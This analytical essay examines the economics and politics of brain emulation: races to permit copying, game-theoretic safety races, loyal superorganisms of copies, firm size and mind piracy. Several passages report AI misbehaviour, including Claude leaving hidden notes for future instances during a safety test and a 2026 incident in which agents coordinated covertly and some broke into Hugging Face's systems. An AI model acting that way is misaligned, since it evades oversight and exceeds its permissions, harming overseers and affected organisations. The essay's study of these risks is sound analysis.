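A country that gets emulations first gains a lead, but the lead stops widening once its rivals grow equally fast. If a rival has the technology but restricts its use, the gap keeps widening as long as the restriction lasts. Shulman argues that this would put governments under strong pressure to permit copying.

Shulman begins with a government that dislikes what an open market in emulations would produce. It could limit the number of copies or forbid owners to delete them. Such laws might work within one country, although the police who enforced them might have to be emulations too. But the laws would slow the country's growth, and a country without them would gain an economic and then a military advantage. Other governments could repeal their laws to keep up. If they refused, the permissive country could spread its values as it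 grew, by force if necessary, and a large enough lead might let it disarm them. He concludes that permissive rules would prevail everywhere unless a singleton prevented it.

Suppose two states have economies of the same size. One permits copying and doubles its output every month, while the other restricts copying and doubles every two months. After six months the permissive state has grown 64-fold and the restrictive one 8-fold, so the permissive state's economy is 8 times as large. After a year it is 64 times as large. If the restrictive state repealed its law after six months and then grew as fast as its rival, its economy would remain an eighth the size of its rival's.

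Even a small country could exert this pressure. If it began with 2 percent of world output and doubled its output every month while all other countries doubled theirs every two months, it would produce more than all of them combined after a little over 11 months.

If a law cuts a country's growth rate by a share c, and an unrestricted rival of equal size doubles every d months, the ratio between them after t months is:

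ratio = 2^(c × t / d)

The table gives the ratio after one year.

| Cut in the growth rate | Rival doubles every month | Rival doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.3 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| A third | 16 to 1 | 1.17 to 1 |
| A half | 64 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 |

Shulman had in mind economies that double in perhaps weeks. If an unrestricted economy instead doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's cautious growth model, it would take nine years to become eight times as large as an initially equal economy whose growth rate was halved by law. Governments could negotiate a treaty in that time.

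The cost also depends on what a country bans. Shulman expects the largest gains from superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that contracts, property rights and trade could secure most of those gains without superorganisms. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. If he is right, a country could ban superorganisms at little cost, but capping the total number of copies would still be expensive.

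A larger economy might not bring military power as directly as Shulman supposes. Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the speed of change and the general risks of upheaval. He pointed out that even if soldiers were cheap, we would still not know whether attack costs less than defence, or how fast a country can arm compared with how fast its economy grows. A state with an economy an eighth the size of its rival's might still deter it with nuclear weapons.

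### When both sides would restrict copying

Suppose two governments would both be better off if neither permitted copying. They might still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by permitting it whatever the other does, so they would need some way to enforce an agreement. But they might instead be in an assurance game, in which each would restrict copying if it could be sure that the other would too.

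The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how governments would value these outcomes. Each row shows one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed. A hostile state subtracts half of its rival's gains from its own.

| Situation | Both restrict | It permits alone | It restricts alone | Both permit | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostility | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Assurance |
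| Hostility | 4 | 5.5 | −2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Hostility, but the rival notices three violations in four and responds at once | 4 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 | Assurance |
| Hostility, but the loser keeps a larger share | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Assurance |

Without hostility, a state that permits copying alone gets a payoff of 6, less than the 8 it would get if both restricted, because its dominance comes with lower wages and unrest at home. It therefore has no reason to permit copying if it trusts the other state to restrict it. But with these payoffs, a state should restrict copying only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will.

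A hostile state counts its rival's loss as a gain. Once it counts more than about 29 percent of its rival's gains as its own loss, it does better by cheating. A government that valued growth or power highly enough might rate being the only one to permit copying above 8, and would then cheat even a friendly neighbour.

If a rival can detect a violation and respond by permitting copying too, the state that cheats loses most of its advantage. In the example, hostile states have no reason to cheat if the chance of detection exceeds 43 percent. But the rival must respond quickly. If it took three months, a state doubling monthly would be 2.8 times as large as one doubling every two months. With doubling times of 18 and 36 months, the faster state would be only 6 percent larger.

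*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a harsher penalty for competing AI developers. A team that ignores safety may be exposed, and if it is, customers refuse its products and it earns nothing. Governments could try something similar by refusing to trade with a violator, but this would work only while the violator still needed their goods.

The last row of the table assumes that a state that permits copying alone gets 4 and its rival gets 3, before any adjustment for hostility. Foreign shareholdings or a treaty could divide the gains this way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a related idea for companies, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Sharing the gains makes winning less attractive and losing less frightening. Between states without hostility, it would reduce the confidence each needs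 in the other from 60 percent to 20 percent. However, the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise to share.

### Hanson's case for taxing instead of forbidding

If both governments preferred a world with copying, they would have no dilemma. Hanson argued in 1994 that they should prefer it, since copying could leave almost everyone richer. If angry voters forced politicians to act, he preferred his tax on copies to a ban. With the tax, the economy would grow more slowly than it would without the tax, but faster than it would without emulations.

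Hanson thought delaying emulation would make matters worse, because computers would keep improving and the hardware overhang would grow. The earliest emulations could then gain much experience before anyone else was scanned, and a few lineages might take nearly all the work. He expected this more sudden change to increase the risk of war and social unrest, so he wanted emulation research to go faster.

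This argument applies to a delay in brain research while chips continue to improve. A government that also slowed the growth of computing capacity would avoid much of the problem, though at a higher cost. Hanson also gives little weight to what people could do with the extra time, such as writing laws on copying, negotiating with other countries and buying the shares that he says would protect them.

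Hanson also warned against segregating emulations. Short people could in principle band together and kill tall people, but they have tall friends and depend on the same laws. Violence is more common between neighbouring nations, or between a society and its slaves. He therefore wanted emulations to live, work and trade among humans, and thought it unwise to banish them to space or the sea.

Bans in only some countries face a serious objection. If half the world's governments banned emulations and the other half welcomed them, emulations would end up in separate states with separate armies, the arrangement Hanson thought most likely to lead to violence.

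Rivalry between states also constrains taxation. If an untaxed economy doubled every month, a rival whose tax reduced its growth rate by a third would be one-sixteenth the size after a year. The gap would be smaller if recipients invested the tax revenue. Hanson also advised against especially heavy taxes on emulations because they might give emulations a reason to revolt. His proposal therefore suits a modest tax and slow growth much better than a large tax and fast growth.

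### James Hughes's case for democratic regulation

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson had left out politics. In a 2004 book he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes (2006) then argued about it by email, and a journal published the exchange the following year. Hanson complained, with some justification, that the book credited him with opinions he had never expressed, but Hughes's case for regulation doesn't depend on whether he read Hanson correctly.

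Hughes owned mutual fund shares and accepted that they might rise in value, but he still expected unaccountable elites to decide his future. He objected that a dividend gives its owner no say in how fast society changes or who runs it. He wanted governments to slow the economy down if it began to double every couple of weeks, because such rapid change would be dangerous and leave no time for democratic decisions. He also wanted a basic income that did not depend on owning shares.

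Hanson claimed that competition would select for workers who accept low pay. Hughes answered that societies have changed such pressures before. Employers already prefer people who work long hours and never join a union, yet governments have passed labour laws and abolished serfdom. Compulsory schooling kept children out of factories, which reduced the financial incentive to have children. Similarly, a law could ban drugs that make workers loyal, or reserve 30 percent of an emulation's computing time for its own interests. Hughes accepted that this would reduce the number of copies. He thought limits on copying were legitimate because existing people have rights, while people who might exist have no right to be created.

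Hughes also thought better technology might let governments find hidden emulations at an acceptable cost. He compared evasion to speeding in Connecticut, where most drivers, including him, broke the limit every day. He had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder with police officers would cost too much, but a tracker in each car could do it cheaply. Voters could then decide whether to enforce the limit, raise it, or accept some speeding for the sake of privacy. Hughes admitted that democracies can misuse such powers, citing the American response to terrorism, and he wanted a public debate about the balance between safety and liberty.

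He also argued on practical grounds that most people would find Hanson's future frightening and try to ban emulation, so anyone who wanted the technology had a reason to offer them security first.

Hanson replied that he was open to regulation but that Hughes had not said whom it should help. A lineage with a million poor members might be rich as a group, yet each member might be far poorer than a human with a modest income. Hughes said only "Rich to Poor" when asked whether he would take from humans or emulations, and from large lineages or small ones. Hanson also thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he saw preventing vast numbers of them from existing as a drawback of higher wages.

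Hanson's main objection was that large wage increases would be almost impossible to enforce. Suppose an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the law sets its pay at $100. A business with 10,000 workers must then pay $1 million a year. Its owner, himself an emulation, could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of them would complain. To catch him, inspectors would have to examine every suitable computer or work out how many people each product requires. He doubted that regulation could raise pay to more than ten times its unregulated level.

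The strength of this objection depends on how much hardware each emulation needs. If each needed 20,000 advanced chips, as one estimate for present technology suggests, 10,000 hidden workers would need 200 million chips. That is about five times the world's stock of AI chips in late 2026, and nobody could hide that many. Evasion would become easier as emulations became cheaper, so Hughes's approach is most likely to work early on.

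Hughes's basic income would also require limits on copying, since every new copy might claim it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that a universal safety net would need such limits soon after digital minds became easy to copy. It also objects to unregulated evolution, because this would replace the values of existing electorates with whatever reproduced fastest. These arguments support Hughes's position but make his programme more demanding.

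Hanson observed that regulators would also have to prevent "free wage zones", where employers could run copies without restriction, and that this would require global governance. Hughes replied, "Here we agree." They disagreed about whether such governance was worthwhile, but both recognised that a single democracy could not keep emulated workers' pay high while other countries let employers copy them freely.

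### How races erode safety

Countries would also compete to develop emulation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

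Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If the stronger team chooses safety level s, the weaker one can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning would be worth just under s − 0.2 to the weaker team, while losing would be worth s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = 0.2 / e. The stronger team goes no higher than this, because the weaker team would then gain by overtaking it. At an enmity of 1, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 percent.

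The next table averages over all possible capabilities when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
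| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams raises it here, although it can lower it if capability matters more and each team knows only its own capability. The risk also falls when capability matters more. If μ rises to 2, cutting corners brings a smaller advantage, and the risk for two teams at an enmity of 1 falls from 67 percent to 33 percent when each knows only its own capability.

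The surprising result is that competing teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Sharing information can still help when enmity between the teams is low, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

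Some later work supports parts of this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race affected how safely it played, but the race was short and simple, and this finding came from exploratory analysis. Other work complicates the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a moderate pace is harder for them when capabilities are hidden.

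These results can be reconciled because they concern different information. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage recklessness in a single race without rules, while knowing whether it is keeping a promise makes an agreement easier to sustain. Unfortunately, an inspector who counts a country's emulations may learn both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety harder, and that officials might accept a risk of disaster above 10 percent to avoid falling behind.

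According to *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model applies to any technology that gives the first team a disproportionate share of the benefits and that teams can develop faster by relaxing precautions. Emulation would probably meet the second condition. A team could skip trials on mice, or make more copies of a trusted official before watching the first copy long enough to see whether his character changed. Shulman expects the same pressure to continue after emulation works, as firms adopt changes to emulated minds that raise output but might cause insanity or alter their values.

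The condition about benefits is more doubtful. If output doubled every 18 months, a country that came second by a few months would lose little. Much of the harm from copying would also differ from the single disaster in the model, because low wages would appear gradually, mostly in the country that permitted copying, and its government could still change its policy. The model therefore fits a rush to build the first emulation, or to release an untested one, better than competition over labour law.

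### Accepting the loss of 90 percent

Shulman also worries that a permissive country might be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's people. The individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death and so would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war, and Shulman thinks it would regard their loss as no worse than routine deletion.

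This requires the survivors to be able to rebuild. An economy reduced to 10 percent of its former size must double 3.3 times to recover. That would take a little over three months if output doubled monthly, five years if it doubled every 18 months, and 50 years at today's pace. These figures assume that growth resumes at once. If the retaliation destroyed the only factories that make advanced chips, the survivors might have no hardware to run their saved emulations.

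Killing emulations would not deter a superorganism that could restore them from saved states, so a defender could instead threaten chip factories, power stations and the places where those states were stored. The saved states would be the hardest to destroy, since copies could be kept in many countries, but the superorganism could not be certain that any would survive. It might accept losing nine in ten of its members yet refuse even a small chance of losing them all, because then nobody would be left to pursue its aims.

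The spoils are also uncertain. If each side has 100 units of hardware and the attacker loses 90, it must capture at least 90 of its victim's units in working order to end up no poorer. An attack that completely destroyed the other power would leave far fewer. Bostrom and Shulman later described a more profitable method, in which an attacker could take over the victim's production by hacking or replacing a population of digital minds and leaving their hardware intact. Eckersley and Sandberg's concern about stolen computing power applies here, since such an attack would tempt any state, even one whose people were unwilling to die for it.

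Shulman's example includes only two powers. If a third state also had 100 units and stayed out of the war, an attacker that captured nothing would be left with a tenth of the bystander's hardware. If both then doubled every month, the bystander would have 1,000 units by the time the attacker had recovered its 100. A superorganism that cared about its position relative to other states would have to take this into account, even if it hardly minded losing members.

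Self-concerned emulations might also fear the war less than Shulman suggests. An emulation with a secure backup would lose only its experiences since the last save, provided that someone eventually restored it. If only a tenth of the hardware survived, most of the dead would have to wait for new machines. They would also have to trust their government to run them again when it could run copies of more useful workers instead. Emulations that trusted it would see the 90 percent risk as one of a long interruption rather than death.

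The example also assumes that the population's interests decide whether a country goes to war. Leaders who expect to survive in a bunker have sometimes risked their people's lives, and armies have used pay, discipline and law to get soldiers to fight. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains in war but doubts how far it requires shared values. A superorganism might accept casualties more easily, but other states could also accept many.

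The country that restricts copying could also start a war. If it expects to be an eighth of its rival's size in six months, its best chance of winning is now. The rival could promise not to use its future strength, but once it was eight times larger, no one could force it to keep that promise. A government that would never fight for conquest might therefore bomb its rival's data centres to avoid falling behind.

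## Whether copies would form large loyal groups

A state could tolerate the loss of 90 percent of its people only if those people put the group before their own survival, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms would. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk he gave at Oxford in January 2010, compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body. Shulman argues that market competition would make their members the majority of all emulations because the groups would be so productive. Hanson thinks copying would only make ordinary groups somewhat larger.

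### What loyal copies could do

One gain comes from starting each short job with a copy of a worker saved when she was most alert. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting the worker learn what the job requires, saving her again, and splitting the rest into short tasks for copies of that new state. A member of a superorganism would let a fresh copy replace her when her task ended, but an emulation that cared mainly about herself might try to escape first.

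This raises output once, but better training could raise it repeatedly. A lineage could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

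Suppose the effect of training methods on output has a standard deviation of 5 percent. If 1,000 copies each tried a different method, the best would be about 16 percent better than the average. If the tests were accurate and the gains added up, five rounds would double output. Using a million copies per round would raise the gain per round only to about 24 percent, so most of the benefit comes from repeating the experiment. A method that suited only one person's brain would help only copies of that person, who would pull further ahead with each round.

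The same procedure could select for loyalty. A lineage could question copies, stage temptations and inspect the running software, then copy its workers from a saved state that had passed these tests. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An official offered a large bribe would suspect a test and refuse the bribe. Deleting copies after a limited time would also leave them little opportunity to become disloyal.

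Loyal copies could also limit their own numbers, which would let the lineage recover the cost of the experiments. Patents might help prevent unlicensed copying, but labour would be such a large part of every firm's costs that pirates would gain more from copying emulations than from copying any software today. Shulman argues that copies with the same stable values could keep to a limit without a court to enforce it.

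A single disloyal copy could do the group serious harm. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. The mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. A superorganism would likewise have to notice a copy who was multiplying too fast before she had many descendants.

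### How loyalty would spread

Some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the machine in the survey produces only one successor. A copy who is deleted after an hour's work leaves behind copies who never lived through that hour, and some philosophers who would use the machine might object to such a deletion.

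Others might think deletion is death but still accept it for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her plans and commitments. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about herself.

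Competition would do the rest, because at subsistence wages even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid self-concerned emulations for hardware.

How quickly this happened would depend on the size of the advantage. A superorganism that starts with 1 percent of all emulations and grows 10 percent more than its rivals each month would need four years to become half of the population. If its numbers doubled relative to theirs each month, it would need less than seven months. If the rivals found another way to get four-fifths of the 10 percent gain, the superorganism would need about 21 years. Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only a year or two in human time, so a superorganism with a small advantage might not have time to become half of the population.

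### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that successful groups have often enforced shared values on a small scale but have had much less success on a large one. For example, the parts of a brain share aims more fully than the members of a species do, and the members of a team more fully than the citizens of a nation. This is true even though large groups that act together have always had an advantage in war.

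That record is mostly about groups of people who are not copies. The cells of a body are nearly copies of one another, and they cooperate, which gives Shulman's comparison some force. But copies of people, unlike cells, can form opinions about their work, so the comparison fits a copy who lives for an hour much better than a copied engineer who spends a year away from her lineage.

Hanson also argues that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two devoted copies might both order the same part, or each assume that the other had done so. A reader of his post added that it matters which values they share. Copies who all believe that the individual comes first will each put a different individual first.

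Hanson also thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that a large mind can easily store and reproduce in all its parts. In a brain, values may be mixed up with everything else the person knows, so they could shift as she adapted to her work, and finding and correcting the change could take a lot of resources. Hanson also suspects that making people even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped them to fit into loyal teams.

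Hanson thinks his alternative to loyalty, contracts that copies accept before they exist, would also be cheaper. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and their societies did not need them to be devoted to one another. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other lineages. Once courts enforced these rights between lineages, enforcing them within a lineage would cost little more.

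This is a good answer for ordinary business. A copy's agreement to be ended after an hour's work is no harder to write than a lease, although a copy who changed her mind would be harder to compensate than a tenant. The answer is weaker where no court has power or where control of the courts is at stake. Shulman names piracy and political action as areas where legal methods may fail. A group planning a coup cannot sue a member who reports it to the police, so loyalty would matter most in the activities that governments fear.

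Hanson also objects that copies who are constantly reset cannot learn, and that there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned.

### Fifty projects in one year

Suppose a lineage assigns one engineer to fifty projects, with a separate copy on each, for a year of 2,000 working hours. She starts at a speed of 1 on every project and works faster as she gets to know it. After t hours her speed is:

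speed = 2 − e^(−t/500)

After 500 hours, the engineer is about 63 percent of the way to a speed of 2, and she is almost there by the end of the year. The lineage can let all fifty copies keep learning, or it can regularly replace them with copies of her as she was on the first day.

| Return to the first day's state | Work done by all fifty in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 175,000 units | none |
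| Every three months | 137,000 units | 22 percent |
| Every month | 115,000 units | 34 percent |
| Every day | 101,000 units | 43 percent |

The figures leave out anything a fresh copy could learn from her predecessor's notes, which would reduce the loss. They also leave out the benefit of alertness. If alertness raised her output by more than 74 percent, daily resets would be worthwhile even on these long projects. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies offer a saving of a factor of two or three.

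However, the lineage can have copies that are both alert and familiar with the project. It can save each engineer again whenever she has learned something and is rested, as Shulman suggests for longer jobs, and make the next day's copies from that state. The lineage would accept the 43 percent loss only to be certain of her loyalty, which requires going back to the state it tested before the year began.

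Copies who are never reset can come to disagree while still sharing nearly all their experience. A year adds only about 2.5 percent to the roughly 230,000 waking hours a forty-year-old has lived through, but a person can change her mind about something important in an afternoon. Hanson expects most emulations to take their lineage for granted and to identify with their particular job, team and colleagues. When two of the fifty projects compete for the same money, each engineer may honestly believe that hers deserves it.

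If each copy had a 1 percent chance of turning against the lineage during the year, the chance that all fifty stayed loyal would be about 60 percent. With 10,000 copies, about 100 would be disloyal by the end of the year. If the copies were reset daily, fewer than one would be disloyal at a typical moment, and a disloyal copy would have only until the evening to act. A hundred disloyal officers with access to saved states and weapons could do far more damage than a hundred disloyal engineers, who might pad their budgets.

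This calculation treats the copies as independent, but they would have the same weak points. An enemy who stole one copy could try arguments on her until one worked, then use it on all the others. Resetting them would not help, because every fresh copy would be as easy to persuade as the last. A disloyal copy might also reach her successors by hiding a message in her work. Hadfield and Koh report similar behavior in a safety test of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

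Loyalty tests would reduce output much less than constant resets. If each engineer spent one working day in twenty on tests, the lineage would lose 5 percent of its working time. The tests might miss some disloyalty, but they would be enough for most engineering. Constant resets suit work that requires a great deal of trust but little experience, such as guarding a weapons store.

At the end of the year, the lineage has fifty engineers who are each nearly twice as fast on one project as on the other 49. If the lineage keeps only one of them, it loses what the other 49 learned. A single engineer who had divided the year equally would have spent 40 hours on each project and reached a speed of only 1.08. To match all the specialists, she would need fifty years of experience and would have to remember the first projects when she finished the last.

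### Merging what the copies learned

The lineage would not have to choose if it could merge the fifty engineers into one. Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider how this might work in *Coalescing Minds*. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut these, the halves behave in some ways like separate minds. Connecting two brains on a similar scale might combine two minds into one. If both brains were emulations on the same computer, linking a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be little different from linking two neurons within one brain.

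A merged mind could notice connections that neither person would have known to look for. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist, who could find a link between their fields by talking only if one of them first guessed that some of the other's knowledge was useful. Merging could also end free-riding, because members would no longer have private aims that competed with the common one, and each could be sure that the others meant what they said.

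Joining the copies' brains would take time, because brain areas learn through experience what signals from other areas mean. Sotala and Valpola expect that joining a brain to an artificial extension would take at least days, and more likely months or years. Emulations could shorten the wait by running faster. The fifty engineers would have an advantage over strangers, since their brains had identical wiring a year earlier. It might be possible to add up the changes since then, but changes made by fifty projects could interfere with one another, and nobody has tried anything of the kind.

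The minds would also have to agree. Two communists might merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Some people would refuse because they wanted to keep secrets or remain themselves. An enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join the group. Sotala and Valpola still think that selection might favour people who did not mind merging, just as Shulman thinks it would favour people who did not mind deletion.

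They leave open whether skills and memories could pass from one mind to another without values. This matters more for Shulman's argument than the mechanics do. If they could, the lineage could add the year's lessons to the engineer it had tested and copy her again, which would largely answer Hanson's objection about lost learning. If values came along, merging fifty engineers would also add fifty sets of new attachments. If early emulations are closed boxes, as Hanson assumes, the conflict between learning and loyalty remains.

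### What copying does to the size of firms

Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not employ everyone. A large firm can divide work more finely, but its managers know less about what happens below them, and its employees and executives have aims of their own. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson observes that firms that need active chief executives should pay them more, so executives may try to look necessary by interfering more than is good for the firm.

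Copying would reduce some of these costs. A firm could train one worker and copy her instead of searching for thousands. Loyal copies would have less reason to build up their own power within the firm. A worker who changed jobs could leave a copy in her old job, so the firm would keep her knowledge of it. In the post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai similarly argues that if all the copies of an AI system served one person, a company made of them could profitably take over a much larger part of the economy than companies now hold.

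Even loyal copies would have limited attention. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers whose routine work takes less time while some decisions still need a person. If each subordinate takes up at least 2 percent of a manager's time, nobody can manage more than 50, however quick the routine work becomes. A firm of a million workers would then need four layers of managers. *The Headless Firm* (2026) uses an older idea, that some control is lost at each layer. If each layer passed on 90 percent of what the top intended, 66 percent would remain after four layers. At 99 percent, which loyal copies might achieve, 96 percent would remain. But *The Headless Firm* notes that AI makes it cheaper to buy from outsiders, which favours smaller firms. Copied workers who were easy to test and hire could have the same effect.

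Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, combine these effects in a model of firms staffed by people and copied AI workers. They separate competence, meaning skill at the task, from coordination, meaning how well workers build on what their colleagues do. More competence raises output at every size but leaves the best size unchanged. With c for the level of coordination, their illustrative example gives:

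best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

The next table follows from the example. Real firms employ far more than six people, so only the pattern matters.

| Coordination | Best number of workers | Output per worker, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 2.07 |
| Above 1 | no limit | keeps rising with size |

Below 1, better coordination makes the best firm size much larger but soon adds little output per worker. The step from 174 workers to 1,749 raises output per worker by about 5 percent. Hanson could take this as support, since a group that stayed smaller would lose little. Shulman could answer that at subsistence wages 5 percent is enough to drive a rival out of business. Above 1, one giant firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output.

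It is uncertain whether copies of anyone would cross that line. AI copies could in principle pass each other their complete working state, but so far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or failed to check results. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had settled on a false belief about how the test would be graded. Large numbers of copies can therefore act together without serving their owner, and can all make the same mistake.

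Emulations would start with human attention and memory, and could communicate only by talking, writing or sending a copy. They would probably stay below the threshold unless copies could be merged.

A firm made of one lineage would also lack variety. In the same model, six people who are good at coding and poor at writing produce 5 units each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each, because the weaker skill limits the whole product. A lineage could train some copies as writers, but they might still share the original's blind spots. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams whose members have different sources of information and ways of thinking. These members would have worked together before being copied, and the copies would begin, and often end, their lives together. Much of their loyalty might go to the team instead of the lineage.

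Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* goes further, imagining AI copies of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers while a central version absorbs what they all learn. Patel gives this only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. He doubts that one firm would take over the economy, because plans made inside a company can drift away from what customers want, and companies need profits and losses to correct them. Shareholders would also find it harder to supervise managers who knew everything about the firm when the shareholders themselves knew almost nothing.

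### From a team to the world

The case for strong loyalty is best for teams, whose members could share recent memories, work for a few hours or days, and end together before they had time to grow apart. Hanson agrees with much of this. He expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one highly trained person, and thinks this would help them coordinate a little better.

The argument supports the prediction that firms would be larger and have less internal conflict, though most would probably employ several lineages. Hanson expects emulations to trust their lineage more than people now trust their families. That trust would help a firm until members of a lineage began promoting one another over better workers from outside it. He therefore expects firms to adopt strict rules against favouritism, and he expects shifting alliances between lineages to dominate office politics.

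A superorganism could hold only the posts that control a state's police, its army and the computers that store saved states, while everyone else lived under contracts. These posts need trust more than fresh experience, so resets would do less harm there than in engineering, and no higher court could enforce a contract against the people who held them. Hanson himself expects strong central rulers to become more feasible, because they could run faster than their subjects and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies. For these posts, Shulman's argument seems stronger than Hanson's reply, and the danger is greatest if one lineage holds them all.

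Loyalty within a lineage does not extend to other lineages, so it cannot unite the world by itself. Two superorganisms with different aims would face each other much as two states do now, except that their members would be more willing to die for them. They would unite only if one conquered or outgrew the other, or if they reached an agreement that both could enforce.

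## Which problems would call for common rules across borders

Some cross-border problems need only national laws. For others, states can coordinate through mutual recognition, in which each honours the others' decisions, as when one country accepts another's driving licences. Integration under a binding authority takes the most independence from states, so it needs the strongest justification. Emulation would create new cross-border problems through the theft of minds, movement by file transfer and voting by copies, and these problems don't all require the same remedy.

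### Stolen minds

A thief who copied an emulated lawyer's saved state could put the copy to work in a country that did not legally recognise her as a person. The original might never find out. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to fear it because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments.

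The theft would also hurt the lawyer's own country. Suppose her work costs $1 an hour to supply and sells for $1.50, and the extra 50 cents pays for her training. A pirate who ran a million copies around the clock could make a profit of about $4.4 billion a year at that price. If several pirates competed, the price would fall towards $1, and her lineage would lose its margin on every hour it sold. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a state's wealth might consist largely of the skills of its digital minds, so a single act of piracy could destroy much of it.

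A national government could make theft harder by setting security standards for data centres and punishing employees who sold files. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it might also have to limit copies' freedom to sell the valuable knowledge they carry. Emulations would also take their own precautions. In 1994 Hanson thought that some would prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy themselves if anyone broke in. But national police could do little once a stolen file had left the country.

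Under mutual recognition, every state would treat running a stolen copy of an emulation as a crime and free any captives it found. Copyright already works similarly, since members of the Berne Convention protect one another's authors. But a state that refused to join could shelter pirates, and even a state that joined might act too slowly. Captives running at a thousand times human speed would experience a month of legal formalities as about 83 years. Returning the stolen file would not end the crime, because the thief could keep another copy.

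A common authority could send inspectors into any data centre without waiting for the host government's permission. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold digital minds, including private computers, though they do not say that this requires a world body. They propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would examine everything on a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and discard its memories of the search. They concede that cryptography might still make some things easier to hide.

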